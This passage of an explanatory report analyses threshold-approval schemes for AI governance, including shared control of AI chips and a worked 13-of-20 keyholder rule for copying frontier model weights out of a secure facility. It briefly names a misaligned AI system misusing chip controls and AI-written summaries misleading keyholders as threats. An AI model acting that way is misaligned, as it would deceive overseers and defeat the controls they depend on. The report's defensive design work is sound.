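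A group of countries might manage it, however, and Abecassis and colleagues propose that such a group pool its computers, data and researchers. They point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure overstates the available talent because it includes people who have left those countries and may not want to return.

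The best reply to the objection is to let smaller states act together as one approver of chip rules. This would give them a reason to join and a way to resist rules that favoured the largest powers. They would still have to agree among themselves which rules to approve, and each additional approver would make new safety rules harder to pass.

### Power at the centre

Sastry and colleagues fear that an oppressive government could take over an institution with the power to disable the world's AI chips, or that criminals or a misaligned AI system could misuse its controls. The danger would be smaller if the controls applied only to chips designed for large AI data centres. These made up about one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022, so phones and home computers could remain outside the scheme.

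The number of licences a user needs also matters. Suppose three states can issue licences, and each independently has a 10% chance of unfairly refusing a particular user. If the user needs all three licences, he has a 27% chance of losing access. If he needs only one, the chance falls to 0.1%. But requiring only one licence also makes it easier for a dangerous user to find a careless state, so this rule suits ordinary work better than the largest training runs.

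If an international body ran most of the world's advanced AI, its members could keep a separate power to stop it. As with other emergency stops, it makes sense to require only a small number of members to use this power. With twenty members and a 50% chance that each recognises a real danger, at least six would recognise it 98% of the time, but at least thirteen would do so only 13% of the time. If each member wrongly wanted a stop 5% of the time, at least six would do so about once in 3,000 times.

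These figures assume that the members decide independently. If seven of them always followed the same powerful ally, that ally could stop the system whenever it liked. The country that housed the computers could also disconnect the switch when the other members needed it. They might then have no remedy except sabotage or a military attack, which could start a war.

### What exists in late 2026

The cryptography for counting signatures works, and in the GPT-2 trial two organisations used an enclave together without revealing their secrets to each other. There is no public evidence that any states share keys to AI chips, and the agreements that would create those keys have not been put into practice.

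For flexHEG, engineers would still have to develop a tamper-evident enclosure, a trustworthy processor, a way to record each chip's work accurately, and software to check whether that work was allowed. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives estimates for these four projects that total roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not including the work of combining the results. It puts the cost of a major effort at $10 million to $100 million and suggests that deployment could follow within two to four years if the parts fit existing chips easily. Otherwise, states would have to wait for manufacturers to include them in new chips.

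Even a perfect device could not settle every case, because the same calculation may be harmless or dangerous depending on how people use the result. Scher and colleagues would therefore begin with human inspectors who have continuing physical access to the chips, and later replace some of their work with technical controls. Inspectors could start without waiting for new hardware, but governments would have to let them in. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

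## A thirteen-person scheme worked through

An AI company could adopt a thirteen-person rule for one of its own actions without waiting for a treaty. In this hypothetical scheme, the company can copy the weights of its most advanced model out of a sealed facility only if thirteen of twenty keyholders act within the same minute.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft written for an industry task force, describes a suitable facility for protecting AI models from the most capable states. It would keep the weights in an isolated enclave with an outgoing connection too slow to carry off a model, so a full copy could leave only on encrypted drives. It would also require two people to authorise operations on the weights. The thirteen-person scheme keeps those two employees and adds thirteen outsiders.

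Two machines from different suppliers count the outsiders' signatures. Each machine adds its own layer of encryption to the copy and releases that layer's key only after counting thirteen valid signatures. A supplier that built a back door into its machine could remove only one layer. Thiergart and colleagues use the same idea for connections between facilities, which must pass through encryption devices from two suppliers.

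The rule covers only copies that leave the facility. Engineers inside can still run and study the model, because asking thirteen people each time would halt their work.

### Who holds the twenty keys

Blocking a release takes eight refusals, so no employer, country or profession may have more than seven seats. That limit alone is too loose, because two groups with seven seats each could approve a release without anyone else. The scheme therefore gives five countries four seats each, held by a security engineer, an AI researcher, an auditor and a lawyer. All twenty keyholders work for different employers.

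| Seats grouped by | Seats in the largest group | Groups needed to approve | Groups needed to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | 1 | 13 | 8 |
| Country | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Profession | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Any grouping at the seven-seat limit | 7 | 2 | 2 |

Suppose the countries are the United States, Britain, Japan, Brazil and Kenya. If the first three, which are allies, always acted together, they would have twelve votes, one fewer than they need to approve a release. But any two of the five countries could block a release.

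The company that owns the model has no seat because it makes the request, and can already prevent a release by not asking for one. The root key's keyholders are likewise independent of the organisations that run the key. The original rule, in IANA's *Launch TCR Selection*, also excluded people affiliated with the US Department of Commerce, which is a precedent for keeping out a government department as well as companies.

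The scheme needs rules for deciding when two seats belong to the same employer. L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework*, a set of rules for rating blockchain networks, counts several keys as one if they belong to the same entity. The scheme similarly treats companies with a common owner as one employer, and it counts former employees towards their old employer for five years after they leave.

Base's *Security Council* shows why these details matter. Base, a blockchain network, requires nine of twelve members to approve changes to its software. The members are the company Coinbase and eleven outsiders, each representing a separate entity. One outsider is a former member of Coinbase's legal team, and another is a former core contributor to Base. At least four members are based in the United States. Four refusals are enough to block a change, so an American court order could block one even though the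 council has members in several countries.

### Vetting, replacing and removing keyholders

Thiergart and colleagues propose five levels of vetting. At the highest level, candidates fill in a long background form modelled on the US government's and give references, and the vetters interview both the candidates and their references. They repeat the screening every thirteen months. All twenty keyholders would meet this standard, but a separate body in each country would vet them, because a company that vetted its own checkers could reject those it expected to be difficult.

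Thiergart and colleagues accept that private vetting has limits and that companies may need government help. Relying on governments is a problem for a scheme meant to resist them, but each government would vet only its own country's four keyholders. Vetting also cannot prove that someone is independent. *Arbitrum Security Council Recommendations*, written about another blockchain council, warns that a member with a verified identity may still be acting for somebody else. Keyholders would therefore declare their income, debts and investments every year, and an auditor would check a sample.

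Keyholders serve five-year terms, and four terms end each year. A reserve in each country has already passed vetting but has no working key. Reserves are necessary because keyholders may change jobs partway through a term. In Great Britain, employees from across the energy industry hold shares of a recovery key for smart meters, and Smart Energy Code Company's *Key Custodian Nominations* (2019) asked for new volunteers because others had left or retired. Every three months, each keyholder signs a test message that authorises nothing. Base uses a similar check to confirm that its members still control their keys.

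The scheme's grounds for removal come from the root key's rules: lack of integrity, taking a conflicting job, or being unable to serve. These rules have had little testing. ICANN's *Root KSK TCR Review* (2014) reported that one of the 21 original keyholders had resigned and that ICANN had removed nobody on the other grounds.

Any change to the list of keyholders needs approval from fifteen of the twenty and a thirty-day wait. Blocking a change takes six refusals, so a profession with five seats cannot block the removal of one of its members on its own. If a device goes missing, the staff who look after it can suspend it immediately. The threshold stays at thirteen, so a suspension can delay a release but cannot make one easier.

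### One release, from request to record

Suppose that the company wants to send a copy of its model to a government testing laboratory.

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| 14 days before | The company sends all twenty keyholders the same request. It names the model, the number of copies, the destination, the people who will control the copy there, and the purpose. |
| 14 to 4 days before | The keyholders study the request separately, and each records a verdict with reasons. |
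| 3 days before | They exchange verdicts and discuss objections. |
| 12:00 UTC on the day | They arrive at five approval rooms, one in each country, where staff check their identities. |
| 12:20 | They read the request back between rooms. |
| 12:50 | Anyone with a new objection raises it. |
| 13:00 | The counting machines issue a one-time number, and the keyholders have sixty seconds to sign it together with the request. |
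| 13:01 | The machines count the signatures. If at least thirteen are valid, the company's two employees start the copy. |
| 13:35 | The copy is complete, and two couriers leave with the drives. |
| The next day | The laboratory confirms that the seals are intact, and each counting machine sends it one decryption key. |

At 13:00 UTC it is morning in New York and São Paulo, afternoon in London and Nairobi, and 10 p.m. in Tokyo, so nobody has to decide in the middle of the night. The copying time assumes that the weights take up one terabyte and the drives write 500 megabytes a second.

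During the separate briefings, at least two professions check each important fact, using different sources. To find out who owns the laboratory, for example, the auditors consult a company register and the lawyers ask the licensing authority. The security engineers and auditors work only from original documents, so a misleading AI-written summary could reach at most ten keyholders.

The signing devices never leave the approval rooms. Each device has its own box, which opens only with both the keyholder's key and the room manager's key. IANA protects its officers' deposit boxes in the same way. A device works only in its own room and only after its keyholder gives a fingerprint. Thirteen signatures must therefore come from at least four rooms, which one person could not visit in sixty seconds.

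For the read-back, a keyholder in one room reads the details from a counting machine's display to a keyholder in another, who compares them with the original request. A third keyholder calls the company's head of security on a known number to confirm that the company sent the request.

The record contains the request, every signature, every refusal and the reasons for it, and the names of the staff who checked identities. Each room keeps its own copy, so no single office can alter the record unnoticed. The company publishes the vote count but not the names of those who refused.

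### When things go wrong

Suppose first that a storm closes the São Paulo room, keeping four keyholders away, and that two more are ill elsewhere. The other fourteen can still approve the release, but two refusals are now enough to block it. If each person wrongly refuses 5% of the time, the group has about a 15% chance of blocking a sound request. The keyholders should postpone the release for a week, which does little harm because the laboratory can wait. The absent members must not lend their keys to anyone, and the fingerprint checks make this difficult anyway.

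Next, suppose someone bribes all five lawyers. They cannot approve a release without eight other people. Blocking one takes eight missing signatures, so they can do it only if at least three of the other fifteen keyholders are absent. If each of the fifteen has a 10% chance of being away, that happens about 18% of the time. The company can try again on another date, and repeated refusals without good reasons would give the other keyholders grounds to investigate.

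Bribery is much easier when people must act to prevent the damage. L2BEAT's *Stages update* describes a blockchain network where one organisation could steal users' money unless a council reversed a false claim within seven days. Ten of the council's thirteen members had to agree, so the organisation could have blocked the reversal by bribing four to do nothing. Under a thirteen-of-thirteen rule, it would have needed to bribe only one. So a keyholder's silence must count as a refusal, and cancelling a release must never need thirteen votes.

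A false briefing is harder to deal with. Suppose a criminal group secretly owns the laboratory and has forged its entry in the company register. If only the auditors checked who owned it, all five might believe the entry, and the other fifteen keyholders would have no reason to object. If the lawyers also ask the licensing authority, the keyholders have a second chance to discover the truth. It is better to let any keyholder pause the release while the group resolves a discrepancy than to require both professions to sign, which would let either one block a release alone. If a profession fails to produce its report, a reserve should be called in.

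Finally, suppose that at 13:20, while the copy is still running, the laboratory reports that hackers are inside its network. Any keyholder, or either of the two employees, can stop the release immediately. Even if the drives have already left, the laboratory cannot use them without the two decryption keys, which the counting machines withhold once the release is stopped. But once the laboratory has both keys, it has a complete working model that only people at the laboratory can stop, so the transfer agreement should give at least two of them the power to stop it.

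For blockchains, L2BEAT wants emergency pauses by a smaller group to expire, with a waiting period before that group can pause again. Otherwise, someone could bribe enough council members to keep users' money locked up indefinitely. A model that stays in its enclave is much less of a problem than locked-up money, so in this scheme a release should not resume automatically when a pause ends. Each keyholder can pause a request once, for 48 hours, after which thirteen people must sign again. Five bribed lawyers taking turns could delay a release by ten days, but they could not stop it permanently.

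### What permanent readiness costs

This timetable works because the company can wait two weeks. Keeping thirteen people ready to act at any moment would take at least 55 employees working 40 hours a week, or 65 if each is away for eight weeks a year for leave, illness and training. At an assumed $150,000 per person, 65 employees would cost almost $10 million a year, and one person leaving the desk would still prevent the others from acting. Keeping three spare people on duty would raise the number of employees to 80.

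Calling people together when necessary costs far less. If there are four releases a year and each takes a keyholder 24 hours, including study and travel, twenty keyholders would spend 1,920 hours a year on the scheme, little more than one full-time employee works. The root key's keyholders must also be ready for a ceremony at short notice, but IANA's *Call for volunteers as Trusted Community Representatives* offers them only travel, accommodation and a stipend for incidental costs. Keyholders who must spend several days investigating a request should receive proper pay, preferably from a fund that the company does not control.

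Putting people on call is a less reliable compromise than it looks. In *Security Council*, a forum discussion about the Optimism blockchain network, one contributor argued that a six-of-eight council would handle urgent repairs better than a nine-of-twelve council spread across time zones. This is true when members are hard to reach. If each member has a 60% chance of answering in time, the smaller council can act 32% of the time and the larger one 23%. If each has a 90% chance, the larger council does slightly better, at 97% compared with 96%. A company that may need to act urgently should therefore first find out how often its keyholders answer at night.

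### The same rule in an electricity control room

Requiring approval from thirteen of twenty people would make minute-by-minute control of an electricity grid dangerous. Operators must keep supply and demand in balance, and a power station can fail without warning. FERC (2017), the US energy regulator, approved a standard that gives the organisations responsible fifteen minutes to bring the imbalance back within set limits after a large, sudden loss of supply. It also ordered changes to address its concerns about extensions of that period.

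If approvers take five minutes on average to respond, a thirteen-of-twenty group takes about five minutes to approve one instruction. That would use up a third of the time allowed before the operator could act. If the operator had to give four instructions and see the effect of each before seeking approval for the next, the approvals alone would take about twenty minutes.

Thirteen operators in the control room could answer faster, but filling one operator's position would then take 65 employees. They would also read the same instruments under the same pressure, so they would be poor checks on one another. It is safer to let one trained operator act within fixed limits and review the decisions later. NERC's *BAL-002-3*, a later version of the standard, requires organisations to keep evidence of compliance for the current year and the previous three.

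The rule is much better suited to the master keys that the equipment relies on. Smart Energy Code Company's *SMKI Recovery Key Guidance* explains how the British energy industry decides whether to use its recovery key for smart meters. If someone steals or loses a key that the meters trust, the industry can use the recovery key to issue new meter credentials, which may avoid the cost of replacing the meters.

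A committee makes the decision, and meets on the day it learns of the problem if practicable. The company that runs the smart-meter network must wait for this decision but can meanwhile check which key custodians are available. The committee normally waits if better information is coming, and decides sooner if the harm is growing. It must weigh the safety and continuity of the energy supply, the number of consumers who would benefit and the costs against the risk that using the recovery key will make it easier to compromise later. The committee practises at least once a year and reviews each real decision afterwards.

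A thirteen-of-twenty rule could fit into this procedure, because the people involved already expect to spend hours or days on it. The custodians have a narrower job than the keyholders in the weights scheme, because the committee decides whether to use the key and the custodians then bring their shares together. An attacker would have to corrupt or deceive both groups, but custodians who treat the committee's decision as final may check very little themselves.

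Whoever calls the meeting can also influence the result. Smart Energy Code Company's *SMKI Document Set Review Conclusions* includes a rule that the committee's stand-in chair must be sufficiently independent of any company or class of companies. The weights scheme needs a similar rule, because a convenor who opposed a release could choose a day when its supporters were away.

### What the extra ten approvers buy

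A company could instead require consent from three of seven keyholders and an independent reviewer, plus a three-day wait during which someone checks the decision. The table compares this scheme with the thirteen-of-twenty rule, both alone and with the same reviewer and wait added. Its figures are based on the assumptions that a single event has a 0.1% chance of compromising every keyholder but does not affect the reviewer, and that the check catches half of all wrongful releases.

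| | 3-of-7 with reviewer and wait | 13-of-20 alone | 13-of-20 with reviewer and wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who must consent | 4 | 13 | 14 |
| Fewest people who can block | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Wrongful release, if an attacker has a 5% chance of controlling each person | 0.012% | 0.10% | 0.0025% |
| Wrongful release, if that chance is 30% | 5.3% | 0.23% | 0.034% |
| People to recruit | 8 | 20 | 21 |
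| Hours a year for four releases | 768 | 1,920 | 2,016 |

Against the weaker attacker, the smaller group with a reviewer and a wait is about eight times as safe as thirteen-of-twenty alone, and needs less than half as many people. Adding ten approvers to that smaller group reduces the risk from the weaker attacker only about fivefold, from 0.012% to 0.0025%, but reduces the risk from the stronger attacker about 155-fold.

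The obvious weakness of the smaller scheme is that the reviewer can block every release. A deputy could step in when the reviewer is ill, but if either of them could consent, an attacker could choose which of them to target. Requiring a second reviewer only when the first refuses would at least allow the refusal to be challenged.

The case for thirteen therefore depends on who is likely to attack. Thiergart and colleagues plan for an operation comparable to a thousand experts working for years with up to $1 billion. An attacker with $1 billion could offer each of the thirteen keyholders about $77 million, so the cost of bribes would not protect the model. As with coercion, the extra people help mainly because any of them might raise the alarm. If each has a 20% chance of doing so, an attacker could approach all four people in the smaller scheme undetected 41% of the time, but all thirteen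 keyholders only 5% of the time.

Even against this attacker, Thiergart and colleagues ask for only two people to authorise operations on the weights, and rely on isolation, slow connections and continuous monitoring for much of the remaining protection. A company without those measures should adopt them before recruiting twenty keyholders, because a thief who can copy the weights over the network does not need the keyholders' approval.
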